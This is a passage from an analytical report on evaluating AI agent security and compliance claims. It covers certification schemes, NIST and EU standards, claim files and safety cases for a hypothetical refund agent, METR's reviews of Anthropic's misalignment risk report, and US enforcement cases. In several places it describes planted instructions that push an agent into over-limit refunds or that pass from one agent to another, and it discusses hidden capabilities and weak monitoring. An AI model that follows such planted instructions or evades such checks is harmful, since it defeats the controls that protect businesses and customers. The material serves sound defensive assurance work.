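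Calling the combination "comprehensive" may still overstate its coverage, because neither part examines how a particular customer sets up its agents, and buying the two together doesn't make either more thorough. As with a SOC 2+ report, a buyer should check whether the accountant's signed opinion names the second set of criteria. If the AIUC-1 certificate is a separate document, the accountant may have given no opinion on the attack tests.

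### STAR for AI and ISO/IEC 42001

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry group, runs a public registry called STAR in which cloud companies publish information about their security. CSA added STAR for AI in October 2025. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, based on CSA's AI Controls Matrix. One route to Level 2 adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A company that displays both the ISO and the Level 2 badges may therefore have had only one outside audit.

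The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) matrix leaves more room for judgment about testing than AIUC-1 does. CSA's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* tell companies to hire qualified independent assessors and include adversarial testing "where applicable". A company could decide, perhaps rightly, that adversarial testing isn't applicable to a simple agent, but a buyer would want to see the reason. CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* direct auditors to inspect plans and risk assessments and to verify the results of earlier audits and tests, so an auditor could follow them without attacking the agent.

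The registry's main advantage is that anyone can read the answers. A buyer can check a published answer against the product, and a competitor or former employee can notice a false one. That gives companies a reason not to exaggerate, though many of the answers are their own unaudited statements.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies less directly to individual agents because it covers an organisation's management system. If a company is certified in March and launches new agents in April, those agents can fall within the certificate's scope immediately, although no auditor has seen them. The certificate supports the claim that the company has a process for assessing such agents before release. A buyer can ask for the risk assessment and test records for a particular agent, which a certified company should be able to find quickly.

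Zeltser recommends checking for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. That makes sense for an agent that handles money or sensitive records, but a small vendor with a low-risk agent might reasonably spend what certification would cost on better testing instead.

| | AIUC-1 | STAR for AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | An agent that the vendor names | A company's controls for its AI services | An organisation's management system for AI |
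| Attack tests | Required | "Where applicable" in the controls matrix | The company decides what testing its risks call for |
| How often | At least every three months for outside tests | Depends on the level and the company's plan | Auditors visit at least once a year, but don't normally attack agents |
| Who does the outside checking | AIUC tests and an auditor reviews controls | Nobody at Level 1, and an ISO auditor on one route to Level 2 | A certification body |
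| Who pays | The vendor | The company | The company |
| What a buyer can see | The certificate, and the report on request | Answers in a public registry | The certificate, and sometimes the Statement of Applicability |
| What ends it | Expiry after twelve months, or missed tests | An outdated entry, or loss of the certificate behind it | Expiry after three years, suspension or withdrawal |

A certification body should also be willing to withdraw a certificate. TÜV NORD's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* requires someone other than the auditors who examined the company to decide on a suspension. This is a useful safeguard because auditors may be reluctant to admit that a company they passed has serious problems. A buyer could ask AIUC who makes this decision when one of its quarterly tests goes badly.

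### NIST's guidance for agents

NIST is developing several AI security documents that vendors will want to cite. They are voluntary guidance for most companies, and NIST does not certify anyone against them.

NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project adapts the SP 800-53 control catalogue to AI. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and another for several agents that work together. The multi-agent overlay is needed because an agent can pass a planted instruction to another agent with wider permissions, so limiting each agent separately may not be enough.

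These overlays could greatly reduce overstatement. A vendor mapping its gateway to a general control on least privilege now has to guess what the control means for an agent, and usually guesses in its own favour. An overlay would give the vendor and the buyer the same text to debate. US agencies already assess systems against SP 800-53, so an assessor could include the overlay's controls. The result would be a finding about one system and wouldn't entitle a vendor to call its product "COSAiS certified".

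The Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, starts from the Cybersecurity Framework instead. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025. For each of the framework's outcomes, the draft considers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. A buyer should check which of these a vendor's mapping covers, because a product that uses AI to find intruders on a network may support many of the outcomes for defence without protecting the buyer's agents.

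In early 2026 CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the agent hijacking tests, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, a still broader effort to encourage industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. It is a programme of work, so there is nothing yet for a product to conform to. A vendor that takes part may learn useful things and influence later standards, but the claim "participant in NIST's agent initiative" describes only its involvement in meetings and comments and provides no information about its product.

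Because drafts change, a vendor that claims alignment with any of these documents should give the version and date.

### European standards

Under European law, when a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are those that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the Commission has listed officially. European bodies are drafting such standards for two relevant laws.

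Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions both training-data tampering and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection is arguably an example of such an input, but the Act doesn't name it or specify what level of resistance is "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The standards will have to supply much of the missing detail. A standard that requires a company to test its agent against adaptive attacks would be far more useful to buyers than one that only requires it to consider the risk.

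The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU. It is likely to matter more than the AI Act to vendors of agent security products. A gateway that a customer installs is ordinary software in most respects, so the vendor has to handle its vulnerabilities and supply security updates. The customer may separately fall under the AI Act if it uses the protected agent for a high-risk purpose such as screening job applicants.

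The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when a product covered by the first is also a high-risk AI system. Under certain conditions, the Cyber Resilience Act lets such a product count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but companies still need to know which technical measures satisfy both laws. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported that nobody had published a mapping between the two laws' standards.

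Vendors will probably fill that gap with their own mappings. A mapping published by the standards bodies would be better, especially if it labelled each link as NIST recommends and explained what each standard requires that the other doesn't.

Private schemes can't take the place of harmonised standards. Sensiba writes that AIUC-1 "operationalizes" existing frameworks and emerging laws such as the EU AI Act. An AIUC-1 test report could be useful evidence in a company's AI Act documents, since both concern resistance to attack. But AIUC-1 isn't a harmonised standard, so its certificate doesn't create a presumption that an agent complies with the Act.

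## What evidence to require for an AI agent safety claim

A certificate or audit report covers what its issuer examined, which may not include the buyer's main worry. For example, a shop about to let an agent issue refunds may mainly want to know that the agent can't pay out large sums on its own. An AIUC-1 certificate or SOC 2 report is unlikely to settle that for the shop's own setup, so the shop has to write the claim down and decide what evidence would be enough.

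### The claim file

One way to do this is to keep a claim file, a page or two that records a single claim and everything that supports it. Suppose the vendor of the gateway in front of the refund agent says that no refund above $200 goes out without human approval. The shop's file might look like this.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | The agent can't issue refunds of more than $200 on one order, in cash, card payments or store credit, until a member of the refunds team has approved that amount for that order |
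| The configured system | The versions of the model, prompt, gateway and payment service, plus the agent's tools, its credentials and the gateway's rules |
| The evidence | A code review and two tests of every payment path, with dates and full results |
| Who produced it | The shop's engineers did the review and the first test, and its internal audit team did the second |
| Its limits | It doesn't cover refunds of $200 or less, or whether approvers notice a bad request |
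| What ends it | A new way to pay, a change to the payment service or its rules, or 90 days. A new model version ends only some of the evidence |

The first entry takes the most work because the vendor's sentence doesn't specify whether two refunds of $150 on one order break the limit, whether store credit counts, or whether the agent may approve a refund through an employee's login.

Vague wording can also make a claim impossible to disprove. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including pausing development. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept a commitment like that. If the gateway vendor promised that "large refunds receive human review as appropriate", a large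 refund that nobody reviewed wouldn't disprove the claim, because the vendor could say review wasn't appropriate.

The entry on limits is needed because a claim can be true and still leave a lot of risk. If an attacker gets the agent to issue 500 refunds of $199 on different orders in one day, the shop loses $99,500 and the claim still holds. A daily cap would limit that loss, and it needs its own claim file.

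Koch would add an accountable owner for each control. For an agent whose large purchases need human approval, Koch lists the evidence to keep: an approval token, the requester's identity, the time and a log that nobody can alter.

### Safety cases, with the crosswalk as an index

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, trace the idea to the engineering of safety-critical systems. The refund claim needs only a small one, with three supporting claims:

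1. Every route by which the agent can issue a refund goes through the payment service.
2. The payment service refuses any refund that takes an order above $200 unless it has a matching approval.
3. The agent can't create or change an approval.

If any of the three claims is false, the refund claim is unproven. Laying out the argument this way shows where evidence is missing. A vendor might present a thousand tests of the second claim, but those tests would not be evidence for the first.

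According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on the argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. For the refund agent, the argument from safeguards is the strongest, because neither a more capable model nor a planted instruction changes what the payment service accepts.

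A crosswalk can index a safety case. The row for PR.AA-05, the CSF outcome on access permissions, would read "supports, in part" and point to the refund claim file, where an auditor would find the tests. Rows without a file are then easy to spot. Rows for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can point to the same file.

### R-BED's levels of evidence

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 5 November 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, proposes a fuller version of such a record. It uses four cumulative levels to grade how well someone has shown that a control works.

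| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| L0, Present | The control exists and is on record |
| L1, Designed | A reviewer has confirmed that the control sits outside the model's judgment, that the model has no way around it and that it fails safely |
| L2, Observed | Measured results under attack or forced failure meet thresholds fixed beforehand |
| L3, Verified | An independent party has verified those results |

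An auditor's finding that a control ran as described for six months doesn't reach L2, because L2 requires someone to challenge the control and measure what happens.

A second scale grades how independent the people who produced the evidence are. I0 is the team that builds or runs the system, I1 is a separate team under the same management line, and I2 is an independent function in the same organisation, such as internal audit. I3 is an outside party "with no commercial dependence on the outcome". A testing laboratory that is paid by the vendor and hopes to keep it as a client would probably not qualify as I3.

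Srivastava applies the scheme to an invented refund agent. When testers plant instructions in notes that the agent reads, it attempts an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials. The testers then force 25 over-limit requests, and none goes through. The true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the company's 10% maximum, so the claim stays "unresolved". The company adds a separate authorisation service, and an independent reviewer forces 60 more requests, none of which succeeds. The upper bound on the failure rate falls to 6.0%, which is low enough for a pilot covering 5% of customer tickets for 30 days.

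The result can depend on the formula. Srivastava's list of sample sizes uses a one-sided bound, under which 29 clean trials are enough for a 10% threshold. The refund example uses a two-sided interval, which puts the upper bound for 29 clean trials at 11.9%, above the threshold. A claim file should therefore set the formula along with the threshold.

Srivastava states that nobody has validated R-BED empirically and acknowledges not being independent of the method. Every count in the refund example is invented, and seven hypotheses about whether the method helps are untested. According to the paper, most of the ingredients are established practice. The levels are useful as labels, but there is no evidence yet that companies using them make better decisions.

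### What each kind of evidence adds

The shop can learn from a crosswalk row that the vendor believes its gateway has a relevant approval feature, but not whether anyone has switched the feature on for this agent or set the limit to $200. Somebody has to check the settings before the control reaches even L0.

**The vendor's SOC 2 report** adds some confidence, as it did for the prompt-injection filter, that nobody at the vendor will break the approval step by accident or on purpose. The report probably leaves control of the $200 rule itself to customers.

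If the shop has its own SOC 2 report that covers refunds, the accountant may have picked 25 large refunds and found an approval for each. How strong this evidence is depends on where the sample came from. A sample from the bank's record of outgoing payments could reveal a refund that bypassed the approval queue, but a sample from the queue can't, because the queue contains only refunds that went through it.

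**A code review** shows where the limit is enforced. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's prompt, the reviewer can stop there, because a planted instruction might cause the agent to ignore it. If the limit is in the payment service, the reviewer can check whether the service adds up several refunds on one order, converts foreign currency before comparing amounts, and refuses payment when the approval system is down. The reviewer also checks whether the agent's credentials would let it write an approval. A good result brings the control to L1.

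**A test of every payment path** shows what happens in practice. Suppose the shop's engineers list seven ways for the agent to issue a refund, including card refunds, bank transfers, store credit, a bulk upload and a request through another agent. They try to send $250 through each without approval. Six block the refund, but the store credit path issues it. That single failure disproves the claim. After fixing the store credit path, the engineers repeat all seven tests, because the fix may have broken something else.

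As with a spending cap, trying each path once is more informative than repeating one blocked request. Srivastava's example is weak in this respect because all 60 forced refund requests go through one test gateway.

**An independent retest** is most useful if the new testers list the paths themselves before they see the engineers' list. They might notice that the agent can open a web browser that is still logged in to the staff refund page. The engineers' clean result would have been accurate for the seven paths they tested, but it would not have covered this eighth one.

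None of this shows that the human approvers catch bad refunds. Srivastava would give credit for human oversight only after testing it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The shop could mix 20 bad refund requests into a normal week's requests. If the approvers let 15 through, the claim that a person approves every large refund is still true, but they stop only a quarter of the bad ones.

Once the agent is live, the shop can check each day that every refund in its bank and store credit records has a matching approval. This check finds a failure only after the money has gone, but it costs little to run and covers every refund rather than a sample.

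### When the model changes

Suppose the shop has all this evidence, and then the model's provider retires the version the shop tested. The shop moves the agent to a new model and changes nothing else.

In R-BED, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. The effect of a change depends on its size and how critical the changed component is. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, while a major change to a merely relevant one calls for a retest. A minor change to a peripheral component has no effect. Applying the same idea to the shop's evidence gives something like this.

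| Evidence | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| Crosswalk row and SOC 2 reports | Still valid for what they covered, which was never the model's behaviour |
| Code review of the payment service | Still valid, because the code is the same |
| Over-limit requests that testers sent straight to the payment service | Still valid |
| Attempts to talk the agent into evading the limit | Lapsed |
| The list of payment paths | Needs another look, since the new model may use tools in ways the old one couldn't |
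| The test of the approvers | Needs repeating, since the new model may write more persuasive requests |

The independent retest splits in the same way, into requests that bypassed the model and attempts to manipulate it.

In Srivastava's stricter example, a major model change invalidates the evidence that the server refuses over-limit refunds, because the record lists the model as a critical dependency. That is odd, since the claim is that the server refuses them "regardless of model content". Srivastava calls these dependencies illustrative, and a cautious company might rerun the test anyway. But a company that marks every dependency as critical has to collect its evidence again after each update, and marking too few leaves it relying on stale results. Buyers should read the list of dependencies as carefully as the results. They should also watch for small edits, because R-BED doesn't yet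 model the cumulative effect of minor changes.

If the $200 limit had existed only in the prompt, nearly all the useful evidence would no longer be valid. Evidence about a limit outside the model stays valid longer, which is another reason to put the limit there.

### Receipts, signed proofs and machine-readable files

Several newer proposals aim to produce better evidence while the agent is running. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) starts from the premise that compliance evidence is not the same as control, because a company can have logs, dashboards and permission checks and an invalid action can still take effect.

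In Sure's invented example, a finance agent gets a request to pay a supplier $75,000, and company policy requires extra approval for payments above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it before any instruction reaches the bank. The system then writes a receipt recording the requester, their authority, the policy version applied and the decision. Afterwards, testers add the approval and replay the request, which should now go through.

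Repeating the $250 refund request with approval improves the test, because a broken payment tool would also refuse the request without approval. If the second request succeeds, that shows the rule caused the first refusal. Receipts are weaker evidence, because a payment that bypasses the system leaves no receipt. Sure also reports large improvements in the finance agent's scores in a column headed "Observed difference", but these figures come from an illustrative case and were not observed.

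#### Proving that a guardrail ran

Someone who uses another company's agent over the internet can't see whether the advertised guardrail is switched on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to prove it without exposing the company's agent:

1. The developer runs an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates the code running in it.
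2. The environment computes a fingerprint of the guardrail program.
3. For each response, it signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a second one of the user's request and the agent's response.
4. The user works out the expected fingerprints from the public code and the conversation, and compares them.

In tests, the check caught all 10 attempts to run altered guardrail code and all 200 attempts to alter the signed statement or the response. Running the agent this way made it 25% to 38% slower. It also raised the server cost about 18-fold, from roughly $8 to $140 a month.

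This is stronger evidence than an auditor's sample that a control ran, because a user can check any response individually. It doesn't show that the control works. One guardrail in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer could study its public code and find inputs that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. Users also have to trust the cloud provider whose hardware signs the statement. For the refund agent, the method could show that the gateway applied its $200 rule to a particular request, but not that every other payment path was closed.

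#### Evidence that software can read

NIST's OSCAL format has separate document types for describing controls, selecting them, explaining how a product implements them, planning tests, recording results and tracking repairs. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adds 16 fields for AI, including the reason for choosing a threshold and whether a failed check blocks the system or only raises a warning. A single file can refer to the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, so a company could keep a claim file and its crosswalk index together with the code.

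The team tested the format on a credit scoring model and a medical imaging system, not on agents, and the lead author works for the company behind the software. The credit example also shows that well-organized evidence can still need checking. The results table gives a gender fairness ratio of 0.818, just above the pass mark of 0.80, while a breakdown in the text gives 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may measure different things, but a program that reads only the "pass" would miss the discrepancy.

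### Matching the evidence to the possible harm

Few companies could justify all this work for every agent. Sure notes that an agent that summarises public FAQs doesn't need the same evidence as one that can issue refunds or change access rights. Srivastava's rule is to judge the possible harm before counting any controls. Otherwise a vendor could argue that its product makes the agent low-risk and that the product therefore needs little evidence.

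| | Drafts text for a person to send | Issues refunds up to $200 | Pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before launch | A check that it can't send or publish anything, and the vendor's own test results | A code review, a test of every payment path and a daily cap | The same, plus a test of the approvers |
| Who should test | The team that uses it | Engineers who didn't build it | An independent team or outside testers |
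| When to look again | Once a year, or when it gets a new tool | After relevant changes, and at least every six months | After relevant changes, and at least every 90 days |

R-BED gives illustrative limits on how long an approval lasts, from 90 days for the most serious risks to a year for the least serious. These limits are only starting points.

A less obvious danger can need more evidence than an obvious one. In Srivastava's refund example, an unauthorised refund counts as moderate harm because the company may get the money back, while showing one customer's data to another counts as high-consequence because nobody can undo it. For high-consequence harm, R-BED requires L2 evidence for any control the company relies on, expects L3, and doesn't accept evidence only from the team that builds or runs the system. The refund agent's access to customer accounts may therefore deserve a harder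 test than its spending limit. A drafting agent can also become dangerous if it reads confidential files and can open web links, since a planted instruction might make it send data out through a link.

### How outsiders judged Anthropic's safety evidence

AI developers make much broader safety claims than the gateway vendor does, and outsiders have begun to review those claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI.

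| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to systems, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception |
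| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, with inspections of sites and hardware at short notice | Very little, if it works as intended |

According to the proposal, only AAL-1 was achievable in January 2026, and the top two levels might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including AIUC and the non-profit METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. The proposal is still useful to buyers because each level specifies what the auditor took on trust. The proposal also calls for audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

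Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. For harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend), it gives eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims, and a list of limitations. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought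 its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The numbered structure lets a reviewer accept the conclusion while rejecting some of the support for it. Which support the reviewer accepts matters because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, the conclusion may lapse with the next model, much as the manipulation tests of the refund agent did.

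The reviewers acknowledged the limits of their review, which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying systems themselves. In that respect they had less access than AAL-1 calls for. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Veto power still weakens published reviews as a group, because readers can't know whether companies have blocked others.

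Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. A more thorough review followed in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but they thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had earlier concluded that Anthropic's February report on the same subject didn't adequately support its own conclusion.

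Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. That is a serious problem for reviews like METR's but a much smaller one for the refund claim, because the shop can check whether a $250 refund goes out without approval.

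### Cost, secrecy and other objections

Small vendors may fear that only large competitors can afford this much evidence. Srivastava lists the amount of work the records would take at scale as an untested question. But a vendor can test its gateway once per release and give every customer the results, so each customer has to test only its own payment paths, perhaps in a day or two. An outside retest costs more, but buyers of the same product could split the bill. A small vendor with a narrow claim and a good test also does better under this approach than under one that rewards the longest list of certificates.

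Vendors have a good reason to keep some test details secret, since a published list of successful attacks would help attackers. They can still disclose the version they tested, the number of attempts, how they defined failure, and the results. They can also show the attacks to the buyer's testers under a confidentiality agreement. The testers should be free to say whether the vendor removed anything important.

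METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), rightly disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and listed which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but they know how much. Cotra's objection applies here too, because other researchers can't build standards on evidence they never see.

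There may also be too few testers. Brundage and colleagues list quickly increasing the number of competent auditors, without lowering quality, as one of the field's most urgent challenges. Buyers can reserve outside specialists for agents that could do serious or irreversible harm. A competent engineer can try seven payment paths without any background in AI, and a company's internal audit team can do the retest if the team doesn't report to the people who run the agent.

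The hardest objection to answer is that evidence rules will become another checklist. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every R-BED rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. R-BED already has its own crosswalk to 51 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. Srivastava is careful not to claim coverage, but a vendor could easily use "L3 Verified" as a badge.

To guard against this, a shop can have one engineer open an unapproved payment path in a test copy of the system before the retest, without telling the testing team. If the testers report that every path is closed, their method missed at least one, and the shop shouldn't rely on the rest of their results. Payment card scanners have been tested in a similar way, using an online shop built with deliberate flaws.

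## When an overstated compliance claim becomes unlawful

A buyer who collects this evidence may find that a vendor's claim is wrong, but a wrong claim isn't always unlawful. In US law, much depends on whether the vendor stated a fact or made a vague boast, such as "industry-leading agent security." Courts call such a boast "puffery" and generally don't hold a company to it, because a sensible buyer wouldn't rely on it. "We encrypt every stored prompt" is a statement of fact, because someone can check the database to see whether it's true.

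A court is more likely to treat a claim as a statement of fact if it names a framework, because the court can compare the claim with the framework's text. How much more likely depends on the framework and the verb. "Meets SOC 2 criterion CC6.2" is fairly easy to check. "Follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework" is harder to check because the framework isn't a checklist. A company could use it to look for weaknesses, find dozens and still be following it.

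A false statement of fact also has to fall under a particular law, and each law protects different people.

| Law | Who can act | What they broadly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in some cases investors | The company misled investors about something important to them, usually knowingly or recklessly |
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | The company knowingly or recklessly made a false claim for federal money |
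| FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The claim was likely to mislead customers, or the seller lacked adequate evidence for it |
| Contract law | The buyer | The vendor broke a promise in the contract |

### SolarWinds and the NIST framework

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In an attack discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers installed. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

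Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, in which the company said it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, developed its software securely, and had adequate network monitoring, passwords and access controls (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). The SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown knew of "widespread and persistent failures" in each area. It cited the password "solarwinds123" and a 2018 presentation in which Brown warned colleagues that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable.

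Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024. He treated general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery. But he let the claims about every disputed part of the Security Statement go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so he did not rule that the statement was false.

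The judge analysed only the parts about access controls and passwords, which are easy to compare with a company's records. If a company says it gives employees only the access they need, a list of employees with administrator rights can contradict it. The claim about NIST survived without detailed analysis, so the case doesn't settle what a company has to do before it can say it follows the framework.

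That question would have been difficult at trial. The SEC also relied on an internal assessment in which SolarWinds lacked most of the controls it was checked against, but those controls came from NIST SP 800-53, not the Cybersecurity Framework. SolarWinds replied that the SEC had confused the two documents. This was a good argument, because a company can lack many SP 800-53 controls and still use the Cybersecurity Framework to assess itself. The SEC's evidence on passwords and access didn't depend on a link between the two frameworks.

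Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* describes another obstacle the SEC faced. To win, the SEC had to show that the defendants acted knowingly, recklessly or negligently to deceive investors. But SolarWinds had written the statement for customers and published it nearly a year before it sold shares to the public, and Brown hadn't drafted it. A customer suing over the same statement would have had to prove a different case.

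The SEC and the defendants announced a settlement in principle on 2 July 2025 but never finalised it. On 20 November they agreed to end the case on the sole condition that the defendants waive any claims against the government arising from it, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) explains. The SEC can't bring the same charges again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

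SolarWinds' chief executive said the dismissal affirmed that his team had "acted with integrity throughout", but no court decided that. The 2024 ruling remains useful as one judge's reasoning about which statements a company can be sued over, but both vendors and critics should be careful about citing the case as a victory.

American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that some in the industry feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing down problems. That worry is reasonable, since a vendor that stops looking for weaknesses would be worse for its customers than one that finds them. The better course is to keep the assessment and correct the public page when the two disagree. If an internal review finds that a gateway records only 80% of tool calls, the vendor should take "logs every action"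 off its website that week.

### Illumina and claims about a product

The SolarWinds statement was mostly about how a company ran its own security. The Justice Department's case against Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers, was about a product, so it is a closer comparison for a vendor's crosswalk.

In July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to resolve False Claims Act allegations. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that between February 2016 and September 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. The government also alleged that Illumina falsely represented that the software adhered to cybersecurity standards, including some from ISO and NIST.

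The claims against Illumina are allegations, and the settlement includes no determination of liability. SC Media reports that Illumina denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty. There was some public evidence of flaws in its machines, though, as SecurityWeek notes that two US agencies warned in 2023 about a component that could allow remote hacking. A flaw alone doesn't make a statement about standards false, since products that follow a good standard still have flaws.

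The Justice Department didn't allege that anyone had broken into the machines. Under the False Claims Act, the government can argue that it paid for security it didn't get, even if no attacker ever exploited the missing protection. An agent security vendor that sells to a federal agency could face the same argument if it knew its product lacked a control it had promised. A private company can't use the Act to recover its own money.

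The case began with a lawsuit by Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, who will receive $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. If a product team skipped the work behind a line in a compliance table, outsiders would struggle to find out, but employees often know, and the Act gives them a financial reason to come forward.

### What the FTC expects behind a claim

The FTC can act against a claim even if nobody has proved it false, because sellers need adequate evidence for factual claims before they make them. It also doesn't have to show that a seller meant to deceive anyone. It has applied these rules to several products that resemble agent security products. All the cases below ended in settlements, so the complaints contain allegations rather than findings.

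#### A product that makes customers compliant

The FTC's case against accessiBe is the closest match to an overstated crosswalk. The company sells an AI-powered plug-in meant to make websites usable by people with disabilities, and it said the plug-in could make any website compliant with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a published set of technical criteria. According to the FTC, the plug-in did not make all websites compliant, and accessiBe also presented paid-for articles as independent reviews.

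The final order, which the FTC approved in April 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. It also bars the company from saying that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. The company can still say that the plug-in fixes particular problems, if that's true.

"Installing our gateway makes your agents SOC 2 compliant" also names a product and a list of criteria and promises every customer a result. It may be even harder to support, because many SOC 2 criteria depend on a company's staff. "Helps you collect evidence for CC7.2" is much safer and usually more accurate.

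#### A percentage without the right test

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate across all types of text. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleged that the model behind the tool was trained to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. Testing found that the tool was around 53% accurate on non-academic text written by AI.

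Prompt-injection detectors can fail in much the same way, as PIGuard did in Liu's tests. A vendor may honestly report a 98% score on its own test set, but the claim becomes misleading when the advertisement implies that the score applies to every customer's agents.

Under the FTC's final order of August 2025, Workado can't advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence", and it has to keep that evidence. According to CyberScoop, Workado must have the evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats it, so a test from last year may not be enough for a product that changes every month. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, which would give customers something close to a public claim file.

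The orders don't specify how many test cases are enough. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A vendor that can produce its test set, failure definition and false-alarm rate is in a much better position than one that has a percentage but no records.

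#### A detector with too many false alarms

Evolv makes scanners that use AI to look for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had deceptively claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials turned up the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

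A weapons-scanning trial in the New York subway shows why the claim should include false alarms. The EFF, a digital rights group, reports that 118 of 2,749 scans, about 4%, were false positives. It also reports that 12 knives and no guns were found. If each knife was found through an alert, roughly one alert in eleven was real. The trial can't show how many weapons went undetected.

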